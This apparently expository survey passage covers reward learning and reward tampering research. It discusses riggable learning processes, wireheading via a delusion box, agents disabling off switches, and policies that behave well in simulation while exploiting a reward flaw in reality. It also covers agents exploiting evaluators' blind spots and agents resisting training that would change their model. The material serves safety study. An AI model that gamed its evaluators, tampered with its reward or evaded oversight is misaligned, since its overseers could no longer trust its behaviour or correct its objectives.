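Neither definition contains the environment that the agent is actually in. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the agent knows the relevant probabilities.

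### The child and the two parents

The running example is a child who asks one parent what career to pursue. The child adopts the banker reward function $R_B$ if the parent says "banker" and the doctor reward function $R_D$ if the parent says "doctor". Success in banking comes more easily, so the child would get a reward of 10 under $R_B$ and 1 under $R_D$. The four possible environments, BB, BD, DB and DD, are named by the mother's answer followed by the father's, so in BD the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The classification of the learning process depends on the child's prior, even though the process itself never changes.

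| Child's prior | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, 1/2 each | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four, 1/4 each | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

Under the prior in the top row, the parents agree, so asking either one reveals what they agree on. The rule $\eta$ assigns $R_B$ to BB and $R_D$ to DD.

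With four equally likely environments, no such rule $\eta$ exists, because it would have to assign both $R_B$ and $R_D$ to BD. If the mother says banker, the child is left with BB and BD and is certain of $R_B$, so $\eta$ would have to assign $R_B$ to BD. If the father says doctor, the child is left with BD and DD and is certain of $R_D$, so $\eta$ would have to assign $R_D$ to BD. The process is still unriggable because the child cannot expect to gain by choosing one parent over the other.

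A child certain of BD is hardly learning at all. It chooses its career by choosing whom to ask.

### A child with the wrong prior

In all three rows, the child's expectations come from its own prior, so the numbers are values under $P_A$. The parents' real answers belong to $P_E$, and the definitions do not cover cases that combine the two.

| Child's belief | Real answers | Expected reward (mother, father) | Actual reward (mother, father) |
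|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree | BB | 5.5, 5.5 | 10, 10 |
| The parents agree | BD | 5.5, 5.5 | 10, 1 |
| BD | BD | 10, 1 | 10, 1 |
| BD | DD | 10, 1 | 1, 1 |

The second row is the worrying one because the process is uninfluenceable by the definition, yet the child's arbitrary choice of which parent to ask fixes its reward function. A child sure that its parents agree expects 5.5 whichever one it asks, so it has no reason to prefer either and asks whoever happens to be in the room. It won't find out that the choice mattered, because it asks only once and takes the answer to be what both parents think.

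In the last row the child tries to steer the outcome by asking the mother, because it wants the easy career, but she says doctor. Armstrong and his co-authors also consider a version where asking the mother reduces reward by 1 under both reward functions. A child certain of BD still asks her, since $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 it expects from the father, even though asking her is worse by both the banker and the doctor standards. They call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that any riggable process would lead to it under some relabelling of the reward functions. The certainty is relative to the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. If both parents would in fact say doctor, the child loses 1 by asking the mother, gets the same answer the father would have given, and ends up with 0.

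The child with four equally likely environments is also exposed to manipulation. The mother is the better choice by 9 in BD and the father is the better choice by 9 in DB, so the two cancel under the child's prior. But the child lives in only one environment, and if that is BD or DB, the choice of parent still makes a difference of 9.

The definitions would be too strict if they replaced $\xi$ with the true environment $\mu$ and required that the agent's policy make no difference to what it learns there. Suppose the child may also ask nobody, which leaves it undecided between the two careers. If both parents would say doctor, asking changes its reward function from an even mixture of $R_B$ and $R_D$ to $R_D$. The child's policy therefore affects its reward function, but only because asking is how it learns. The useful question is whether the agent ends up with the right reward function in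 $\mu$, and answering it requires a standard of "right" that does not come from the learning process.

### Reversing a reward without rigging it

An agent with a perfectly accurate prior can still manipulate an unriggable process. Armstrong and his co-authors describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin flip decides which side it plays. If it plays white, it gets a reward of 1 if white wins, and if it plays black, it gets a reward of 1 if white does not win. Before the flip, the agent can swap which reward goes with which side. The chance of getting the "white wins" reward is 1/2 whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and plays to lose.

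If the agent is also wrong about the coin, the process may be unriggable only in the agent's model. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.9 but the agent believes it is fair. The true probability of the "white wins" reward is 0.9 without the swap and 0.1 with it. The agent's choice therefore changes the expected reward function substantially in the environment, but in the agent's model the probability is 0.5 either way, so the expected reward function stays the same.

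Theorem 4 of the paper describes how the two properties are related. Let $\rho$ be unriggable for a prior $\xi$ on a set of environments $\mathcal M$. Then there exist another set $\mathcal M'$ with a prior $\xi'$ and another learning process $\rho'$ such that:

- $\xi'$ makes the same predictions as $\xi$, so that $P(o\mid h_m a,\xi)=P(o\mid h_m a,\xi')$ for every history $h_m$, action $a$ and observation $o$;
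- $\rho$ and $\rho'$ have the same average reward function after every complete history, $e_\rho(h_n)=e_{\rho'}(h_n)$;
- $\rho'$ is uninfluenceable for $\xi'$ on $\mathcal M'$.

The set $\mathcal M'$ can always be the set of all deterministic environments, and $\rho'$ is not unique. Since the average reward functions are equal, both agents assign the same value to any given policy and have the same optimal behaviour.

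For the child with four equally likely environments, the construction assigns $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ to BB, $\tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B$ to DD, and $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ to both BD and DB. If the mother says banker, BB and BD are equally likely, and the average of their reward functions is $R_B$, as before. The child now has a "fact" to learn, but it is a strange one, because in a world where both parents recommend banking, the right reward function penalizes success as a doctor.

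The theorem also applies to the chess agent. Some uninfluenceable process has the same average reward functions as the chess agent's process, and so the same optimal policy, which is to swap the rewards and lose on purpose. Uninfluenceability therefore guarantees little about behaviour if the modeller can freely choose the environments and the reward functions assigned to them.

A designer also cannot tell from the agent's predictions which label is correct. The child asks only one question, and each parent says banker with probability 1/2 under both the prior where the parents agree and the prior with four equally likely environments. The two priors therefore make identical predictions about everything the child can observe, and differ only about what the other parent would have said. Yet the same learning process is uninfluenceable under the first prior and influenceable under the second.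 A designer could not learn from any number of such conversations which of these priors the child has, or which is closer to the truth.

### Counterfactual rewards in a gridworld

Armstrong and his co-authors show how to make any riggable process unriggable by adding a correction to the learned reward function. The correction is the average reward function that the agent expects under some default policy, minus the one it expects after the action it took. For the child who is certain of BD, with asking the mother as the default, the correction for asking the father is $R_B-R_D$. If the father says doctor, as the child expects, the child ends up with $R_D+R_B-R_D=R_B$, so it no longer matters whom it asks. But the correction relies on the child's prediction of the father's answer. If he says banker, the child ends up with $2R_B-R_D$, which neither parent has suggested.

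They also offer a repair based on counterfactuals, with an envelope as the illustration. If an agent maximizes the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence what it is supposed to learn. If it maximizes the reward that the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. If it maximizes the reward that the envelope *would have contained* in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, the process is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still write its own message, but the message tells it nothing about what would otherwise have been there. In general, the designer fixes a default policy $\pi$ and sets

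$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho),$$

so the right reward function in environment $\mu$ is whatever the original process would have learned there under $\pi$.

"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" (2020) tests this on a four-by-three grid. The agent starts with the father one square to its west and the mother two squares to its east. Money, worth 10 under $R_B$, is one square north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under $R_D$, is one square south. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. If it visits neither, it stays evenly split between $R_B$ and $R_D$.

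The researchers compared a standard agent, which used this learning process unchanged, with a counterfactual agent, whose default policy was to walk straight to the mother. For the counterfactual agent, the correct career is whatever the mother would say, and the researchers scored both agents by that standard. Both agents trained by Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring. They explored by acting at random a tenth of the time and had at most ten steps per episode. The researchers ran each setup 1,000 times. The optimal policies and their values were as follows:

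| Prior | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BD | Takes the money: 9.9 | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | 9.5 |
| DD | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 | Asks nobody and takes the money: 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four, 1/4 each | Asks the mother: 5.0 | Asks the father: 5.2 | 2.45 |
| BB or DD, 1/2 each | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 | 5.2 |

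The standard agent makes a recognizable mistake in each case. Under BD, it already knows that the mother will say "banker", but it still walks over to ask her because its reward function becomes $R_B$ only after she answers. Under DD, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids them both and stays evenly split between banker and doctor, which makes the money worth 5 to it. With four equally likely environments, it asks the father because he is closer, although the mother would have disagreed half the time.

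Each prior in these experiments also describes the environments that the agent faces, so $P_A$ and $P_E$ agree throughout and the experiments do not test a wrong prior. The bottom row shows what could happen if the two differed. In that row, even the counterfactual agent asks the father, because it is certain that his answer matches what the mother would have said. In BD, an agent with that policy would hear "doctor", fetch the stethoscope, and score −0.3 by the mother's answer, when asking her would have led to 9.5. Its learning process is uninfluenceable under its prior and it has no incentive to manipulate anyone, but it relies on a false belief about how the two parents' answers are related.

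Further training in BD could make the standard agent worse in another way. Under its original prior, it had no incentive to steer the learning process. As its model became more accurate, it would discover that visiting the mother leads to higher scores and start choosing her for that reason.

### Learning the intended reward directly

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe a simpler kind of uninfluenceable learning, called direct learning. The agent treats the reward function that its user intends, $\Theta^R_*$, as a hidden fact. It starts with a prior over $\Theta^R_*$ and treats everything the user provides, such as corrections, choices or demonstrations, as data $D$ about it. Assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose goal is known only to that person, use the same idea. The agent's actions cannot change $\Theta^R_*$, because the diagram has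 no arrow into it. If the data affects only the agent, carries no information about how the environment changes, and is not itself an input to the reward, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make it more informative.

Even this can go badly. Everitt and his co-authors mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn their preferences faster. But the larger problem for direct learning is the likelihood,

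$$P(D_{t+1}\mid\Theta^R_*,S_t,A_t),$$

which gives the probability of each piece of user data for each possible intention, state $S_t$ and action $A_t$. The agent never observes the intended reward function or the rewards it would give, so, as they put it, the likelihood "cannot be learned from data within the model". The designer has to supply it.

Suppose a user wants either rocks or diamonds, and the agent considers them equally likely. Under the designer's likelihood, each of the user's answers is independently correct with probability 0.9. The user actually wants diamonds, but says "rocks" 60% of the time because the agent's way of asking is confusing. Each "rocks" multiplies the agent's odds in favour of rocks by 9, and each "diamonds" divides them by 9. After 100 typical answers, 60 of them "rocks", the odds are $9^{20}$, or about $10^{19}$ to 1, in favour of the wrong reward function,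 and another 100 typical answers would square those odds.

A designer might notice that the agent expected 90% of the answers to be "rocks" and got only 60%. A likelihood with an unknown error rate would fit the data better but would not fix the problem, because a user who wants rocks and misspeaks 40% of the time gives the same answers as one who wants diamonds and misspeaks 60% of the time. As with the two priors about the parents, the hypotheses make identical predictions, and only an assumption about people can separate them.

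A common assumption is that people are approximately rational, so they choose better options more often. Everitt and his co-authors point out that this does not describe data the agent has tampered with, since a corrupted correction need not look like anyone's rational choice. They add that an agent with a wrong likelihood may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

The counterfactual design avoids specifying this likelihood. The agent predicts what reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, such as going to the user and staying there, instead of inferring what the user means. It can learn to make this prediction by observing how users respond, provided that the mechanisms behind their responses are learnable, stable, and the same in the actual world as in the counterfactual one. The part of $P_A$ that has to be accurate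 is therefore different, because it must predict what the user would have done in a situation that never arose. The agent cannot check that prediction directly.

Even when the predictions are perfect, the design also has the drawback that the agent may ignore corrections prompted by its own actions, because those corrections would not have happened under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. For example, a user who watches a robot break a vase may tell it to be careful with vases, but might have had no reason to mention them if the robot had stood still.

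Direct learning also assumes that the intention being learned is fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops this assumption and lets the human's reward function change over time, partly in response to the AI. It compares eight notions of alignment and finds that each either can permit undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. An agent that treats a changing preference as constant has a wrong model of its user, and it may mistake the effects of its own influence for evidence of what the user wanted all along.

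### Feedback on what evaluators believe happened

The likelihood is hard to specify partly because people respond to what they believe the agent did. In an early experiment with human feedback, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared from the camera's angle to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such approval as feedback on the behaviour the evaluators believed they saw. A system that knew they believed the hand had grasped the ball could then conclude that they like grasping, rather than that they like hands in front of balls.

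This introduces the evaluator's own model, which can differ from the agent's model, the analyst's model and the environment. Lang and Forré represent it with features. Each course of events $\tau$ has a vector $\lambda(\tau)$ that gives the true strength of each feature, such as how many syntax errors a piece of code contains. For each observation $o$, a second vector $\epsilon(o)$ gives the strengths that the evaluator believes are there. The evaluator cares about each feature to some degree, given by a vector of weights $R$. The true value of a course of events and the feedback on an observation are then

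$$G(\tau)=\langle\lambda(\tau),R\rangle,\qquad G_O(o)=\langle\epsilon(o),R\rangle,$$

where the brackets mean that one multiplies each feature's strength by its weight and adds up the results. The system receives $G_O$ and needs $G$.

Assume for now that the analyst knows $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ but not the weights. Lang and Forré prove that the remaining ambiguity in $G$ is exactly the effect on true values of changing the weights in ways that leave all the feedback the same. Let $\Lambda$ and $\mathcal E$ be the linear maps from weights to true values and to feedback, and let $\mathcal V$ be the set of weights that the analyst considers possible. The ambiguity is then $\Lambda(\ker\mathcal E\cap\mathcal V)$, where $\ker\mathcal E$ contains the weight vectors that give zero feedback on every observation. If the ambiguity is zero, the feedback determines $G$. It is zero whenever every true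 feature vector $\lambda(\tau)$ is a linear combination of the believed vectors $\epsilon(o)$. The evaluator may misjudge particular cases, as long as their beliefs across all the cases vary enough.

Their example is an evaluator who grades code. The features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, in that order. The evaluator sees four pieces of code and believes their features to be

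$$(0,1,0,1),\quad(0,0,1,1),\quad(0,3,0,2),\quad(0,0,0,1).$$

The last piece also contains a vulnerability that the evaluator missed, so its true vector is $(1,0,0,1)$. Since the evaluator never believes a vulnerability is present, the feedback contains no information about how much they mind vulnerabilities. A return function that rewards vulnerabilities therefore fits the feedback as well as the correct one does.

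Suppose the evaluator's weights are −5, −2, 1 and 3. The four grades are then 1, 4, 0 and 3. A naive system that has the true features and assumes that the evaluator knows them too will solve for the weights, get 0, −2, 1 and 3, and infer that the evaluator doesn't mind vulnerabilities.

If we add a fifth piece of code with the vector $(1,0,0,1)$, and the evaluator notices its vulnerability, it gets a grade of −2. A system with access to the evaluator's beliefs can compare this with the 3 given to the piece that seemed merely valid, and infer that a vulnerability lowers the grade by 5. It can then correct that 3 to −2. The fifth piece removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misreads the earlier one.

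*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) measures what a policy can gain from such mistakes by its evaluation error, which is the policy's expected observed return minus its expected true return, $\Delta_{\text{eval}}(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)$. An agent trained on the evaluator's uncorrected grades can improve its score by raising either $J$ or $\Delta_{\text{eval}}$. The error is 5 for the code with the missed vulnerability.

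The identifiability result depends on the accuracy of the analyst's belief model. In the example, the naive system's belief model falsely assumed that the evaluator sees everything. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can write down an exact model of what a person believes, so they relax the requirement to a model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the true model can. They prove that a covering model with no remaining ambiguity also recovers the correct $G$.

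To find one, they suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features. They would then get the evaluator's beliefs by prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version that might share the evaluator's blind spots. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. It also requires verifying that the AI model misunderstands the same things as the people whose feedback it is interpreting, which is another claim about the environment.

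Recent work finds the same dependence on accurate models elsewhere in reward learning. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) uses a learned, imperfect model of how the world changes to reconstruct hidden states, then fits a reward function to people's preferences over the results. Whether this improves the reward estimates depends on how accurate the reconstructed beliefs are, so a wrong model can give the system a wrong objective as well as wrong predictions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on inferring rewards from uncertain or fallible people assumes that a person's policy stays fixed, and it studies people who are still learning. A system that treats a beginner as an expert will infer that the beginner's mistakes were intended.

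Even feedback that is always correct in training may not produce an honest agent. As long as the evaluators judge correctly, an agent that honestly reports its beliefs gives the same answers as one that predicts what the evaluators would judge to be true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest agent. After training, the two agents can give different answers to questions that the evaluators would get wrong.

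All these designs assume that there is a correct reward function, defined over what happens in the environment. Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* questions this. People care about things like trees and other people's happiness, which they infer from their senses rather than observe directly. These things are variables in a person's model of the world, and some may correspond to nothing outside it. Someone might want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe they are, even though ghosts may not exist. An AI system that plans with the person's model may make wrong predictions, but its own better model may not contain the thing the person cares about. A commenter replies that the system should learn the person's values along with the prior they would endorse on reflection. Otherwise it could have the right utility function and still make plans the person has no reason to trust, for instance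 because it believes the moon is made of blue cheese.

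## Do designs against reward tampering change what the agent plans or what it can do?

A program fed by sensors usually computes an agent's reward. If the agent can reach the program or the sensors, it may get more reward by altering them than by doing its task. Everitt and colleagues call this reward tampering. Locks and encryption could make tampering harder, but the researchers expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences. They therefore look for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper, though these designs leave it as able to tamper as before.

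### Three agents on one grid

In one version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, two numbers set the reward for each rock and each diamond in the goal area. At first a rock is worth 1 and a diamond −1, even though the user wants diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. Each number also has its own square, and stepping on it switches the number between 1 and −1.

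A standard reinforcement learning agent at step $k$ maximizes the expected value of $\sum_{i>k}R(S_i;\Theta_i)$, which scores each future state $S_i$ by $\Theta_i$, the reward function installed at step $i$. The agent can raise this sum by changing the reward function. Its best policy is to set the rewards for rocks and diamonds both to 1 and gather everything. A rock and a diamond in the goal area then earn 2, although the intended reward is 0.

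The agent can instead score all future states by the reward function installed now, $\sum_{i>k}R(S_i;\Theta_k)$, an approach that Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimization and trace to Schmidhuber. A later reward function no longer enters the score directly, but it still determines the agent's later actions. One version of the agent accounts for this when planning, while the other plans as if it would keep pursuing its current objective.

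| Agent | What it assumes about its later actions | What it does on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | They will serve whatever reward function is then installed | Makes both numbers 1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, with foresight | A correction would redirect them | Avoids the user and the number squares, and gathers rocks |
| Current reward function, without foresight | They will serve the present reward function | Walks past the user, who corrects it, and gathers diamonds |

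The agent without foresight does what the user wants because it wrongly predicts its own behavior. It sets off expecting to deliver a rock, which its original reward function scores at 1. After the correction, it delivers a diamond instead. The original reward function scores that at −1, which is 2 less than the agent predicted.

A proof with a single distribution could not describe this agent. If corrections redirected later actions in that distribution, the agent would have a reason to avoid the user, and if they didn't, the user could not correct it. The safety result needs corrections to affect later actions in $P_E$ but not in $P_A$. The designer built this error into the planning procedure, so more experience of the grid would not remove it.

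The result also depends on where the user stands. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or to look for the user. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would gather rocks. If a number square lay on its shortest route, it would step on the square and switch the number without having planned to. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post about the design by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, says that a clear design principle means "we don't have to guess which agents are safe". The principle does determine what the agent aims for, but which objects it delivers depends on the layout of the grid.

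One benefit of an agent that foresees changes to its reward function is that it would avoid a square that might corrupt that function. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between an agent with this foresight and one without it depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

### Where the three assumptions have to hold

The claims about both current-reward-function agents rest on assumptions that appear in the diagrams as missing arrows. The reward function is *private* if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It is *uninformative* if knowing it does not help to predict the next state, so that

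$$P(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t,\Theta_{1:t})=P(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t).$$

A reward function is *state-based* if the reward it gives a state does not depend on which reward function is installed in that state. Everitt and colleagues state each assumption once, for a single $P$, but each assumption serves two purposes when the agent's model and the true environment have separate distributions.

| Assumption | For a claim about incentives | For a claim about outcomes |
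|---|---|---|
| Private | Must hold in $P_A$ | Must also hold in $P_E$, or changing the reward function will have effects the agent did not predict |
| Uninformative | Must hold in $P_A$, but only for the agent with foresight | Must also hold in $P_E$ if the analyst predicts results from states and actions alone |
| State-based | Must hold for the reward function that scores the agent's plans | The installed program must really compute that function, which is a fact about $P_E$ |

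Suppose a trading partner inspects the agent's reward function before agreeing to a deal. If the agent knows this, it has a reason to install a reward function that looks more cooperative. If it doesn't know, it has no such reason, but a routine update by the user could still lead the partner to refuse the deal. An agent that wrongly expects an inspection may tamper with its reward function and gain nothing from it.

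The second assumption fails if users change the reward function because of something they know. An agent with foresight might then provoke a change to see how the user reacts. An agent without foresight has no reason to do this, because it assumes that its later selves won't look at later reward functions. But it can still do worse without the information. If a user stops rewarding rocks because the slope above them is about to collapse, an agent that ignores what the change implies will misjudge the slope.

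*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly assumes that, given the true reward function, the agent's imperfect substitute for it is independent of the environment. The assumption fails if a designer adds a penalty for stepping on ice because the site has ice.

Checking whether the state-based assumption holds depends on what counts as the state, even though it looks like the easiest assumption to check because it concerns a program the designer can read. Everitt and colleagues suggest that for an agent acting in the wider world, the state could be the state of the whole universe. The state would then include the computer that stores the reward function, and the analyst must choose where to draw the line between $S_t$ and $\Theta_t$. Everitt and colleagues concede that the assumptions often won't hold fully and recommend judging case by case how much that matters.

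They also describe the designs as robust to arbitrary increases in capability, as far as tampering is concerned. That is a fair claim about the agent's incentives, but a more capable agent can also do more damage by accident.

### The delusion box

Tampering with a reward function's inputs can work even when nobody can change the function itself. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* models this with a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program $d$ to the box. If the world produces the observation $o^e$, the agent receives $d(o^e)$.

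For an agent whose observations include its reward, the obvious program is one that always shows a reward of 1. Let $P(DB)$ be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P(DB)$. Not using it is worth at most $P(DB)\,\bar r+1-P(DB)$, even if the agent would get a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

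$$P(DB)>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With $\bar r=0.5$ the threshold is 2/3. The inequality involves only the agent's beliefs, so an agent that is 90% sure a box exists will try to program it even if there is no box, and an agent that has never come across the real box may not use it. Ring and Orseau connect the agent's distribution to the true one by assuming that the agent has explored enough to make $P(DB)$ as high as the argument needs.

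They reach the same conclusion for an agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations and for one that tries to predict its observations, since the predicting agent can use the box to make its observations predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge is the exception, because it cannot learn which world it is in from observations it wrote itself. However, they argue this only for a version that already knows the true environment, and only expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call all these results "statements" with "arguments", not theorems with proofs.

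### Rewarding what the agent believes

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. In one example, the agent can observe a true-or-false variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it predicts the next value correctly. If it watches the variable, it predicts three of every four steps correctly and the fourth half the time, for an average of 0.875. If it always fakes its observations, it has to guess and averages 0.5, so it leaves them alone.

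The agent avoids the box here because it needs information. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without observing it, so it would place no extra value on continued observation. The agent also compares its options using its model, so if the model wrongly predicted that the box would improve its observations and raise its average to 1, the agent would use the box and get 0.5.

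In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that the proposal requires an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is true, but the requirement is no less important, because an agent could model pistols and hair dryers well and still be wrong about its own sensors, which its everyday tasks may rarely test.

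Everitt and colleagues develop the idea as a reward function $R(B_t)$ that takes the agent's belief state $B_t$ as input. A belief state is whatever the agent's predictive model uses to summarize its history, such as a list of probabilities. Suppose the world has two possible states and the agent is 90% sure of the first. One predictive model might record this as $(0.9,0.1)$, while another lists the states in the opposite order and records it as $(0.1,0.9)$. If the reward is the first number in the list, an agent with the first model works to bring about the first state. Replacing that model with the second makes the agent work to bring about the second state, even though the world hasn't changed and both models make the same predictions.

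An agent with foresight has a reason to preserve its predictive model, since a different model could later lead it to act against its present objective. Further training changes the model, so the agent might resist training that would bring $P_A$ closer to $P_E$, unless somebody adjusts the reward function to match. An agent without foresight has no such reason to preserve its model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the predictive model is private.

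Belief-based rewards produce the intended result only if the reward function reads the belief state correctly, the belief state represents the task, and the belief is true. Whether the belief state represents the task depends on what the agent can observe. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares and can stick fake diamonds on its camera lens, but trying to add a fifth fake clears them all. Representing the positions of the real diamonds then helps a model trained to predict future observations, because the agent may see those diamonds again. If the fakes were permanent, the model could predict every future observation without representing any real diamond.

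The grid problem also has a cruder solution, a reward function that depends on the full history and gives reward only if the agent goes up, goes right and stops. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. But the designer must already know which policy works in the real environment, and could more easily program the agent to follow it.

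### A test that compares two beliefs

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, constrain the agent's actions instead. Their agent learns its user's utility function $u$ from rewards, and it has two ways of predicting the reward in a state $s$. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of *observing* reward $r$, and $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that $r$ is the state's true utility. With an honest sensor the two agree. The agent may only take actions that it expects to lead to states where they agree. Everitt and Hutter prove that it then values an action $a$ at

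$$\sum_{u}C(u)\sum_{s}u(s)\,B(s\mid a),$$

which no longer contains the observed reward.

Their example is a chess agent that can reach a neutral position, worth 0, or a lost one. The agent gives probability 2/3 to the true utility function, under which the lost position is worth −1, and probability 1/3 to a rival function, under which it is worth 1. Without the constraint, the agent loses on purpose and jams its sensor at 1. That reading would make it certain that the rival is correct, so it values this plan at 1. With the constraint, it values the lost position at −1/3 and prefers the neutral one.

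The constrained agent may still break its sensor. In the neutral position the uncorrupted reward is 0, so a sensor jammed at 0 passes the test, and the agent is indifferent to whether it jams the sensor. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that removing the incentive to tamper does not rule out tampering by accident or by someone else, so they also assume that the sensor stays uncorrupted unless the agent deliberately corrupts it. This assumption is the only part of the theorem that concerns $P_E$ rather than the agent's beliefs.

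### Agents whose actions someone overrides

Some ordinary learning algorithms produce something close to an agent that plans without foresight. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied settings where the action carried out can differ from the one the policy chose, for instance because a supervisor steps in. They called such a setting a modified-action Markov decision process. They found that whether an algorithm learns from its own current policy's behaviour does not predict how it responds to these modifications, contrary to what earlier experiments had suggested.

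What matters is how the algorithm estimates the future. Q-learning moves its estimate for an action towards

$$R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. The maximum assumes that the agent will get to carry out the best next action. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning therefore converges to the policy that would be optimal if nobody ever intervened. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, replaces the maximum by the value of one particular next action. If the policy supplies that action ("virtual Sarsa"), the agent again ignores interventions. If the algorithm uses the action actually carried out ("empirical Sarsa"), the agent anticipates later interventions but ignores their effect on its current choice. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep the ones that score best, take every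 intervention into account.

The test used an environment where the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3. All 100 training runs produced the same policies. The last column follows from these rewards, without discounting.

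| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

The Q-learning agent estimates that its policy is worth 2.8, because its estimates are for a world without a supervisor. Ten million steps of training did not close the gap of 5.4. Yet Langlois and Everitt argue that this agent may be preferable, since it makes the flaw in the reward function obvious. The evolution strategy found a policy that behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw where doing so increases its reward.

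Ignoring interventions isn't always safer. In two other grids, the algorithms that left an off switch alone also drank a bottle of whisky that made their later actions erratic, while those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. A designer can sometimes prevent both problems by recording the action the agent chose before the whisky changes it, so that the whisky's effect counts as part of the environment's response. The theorems also require the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often, which is impossible if a supervisor always blocks a dangerous action.

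These results hold for problems small enough that the algorithm can store a separate estimate for every state and action. Kenton and colleagues later redrew the setting with an extra variable between the chosen action and the world, and noted that an agent generally does worse than optimal if it ignores what it knows about overrides. Their method for identifying agents assumes optimal play after every change, which implies that an agent will respond to a new override rule, but a Q-learning agent would not.

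### Does reward track the task or the signal?

In all these designs, the agent could in principle be given the right objective and still have a wrong model. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a problem that a better model makes worse. The paper's idealized agent must infer its goal from its observations. People send it a large reward when something about the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

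As long as the reward signal works properly, the hypotheses "reward tracks the task" and "reward tracks the signal" fit the data equally well. Their predictions differ only if the agent interferes with the signal. If it does, it receives the high reward that the second hypothesis predicts, because the reward it receives is the signal. An agent that believes the second hypothesis is therefore correct about $P_E$.

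Everitt and Hutter had already pointed out that a utility function which values the reward signal fits any observed reward, tampered with or not. They suggested that its prior probability might be too small to matter. Whether it is depends on how long the agent plans ahead. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 per step by doing its task and gives the signal hypothesis probability $w$. It can spend one step on interfering with the signal. If reward tracks the task, it gets 0 for that step and then goes back to work. If reward tracks the signal, it gets 1 on every step from then on. With 1,000 steps left, the test is worth making if

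$$1000w+799.2(1-w)>800,$$

which holds for any $w$ above about 0.4%. With two steps left, $w$ would have to exceed 2/3.

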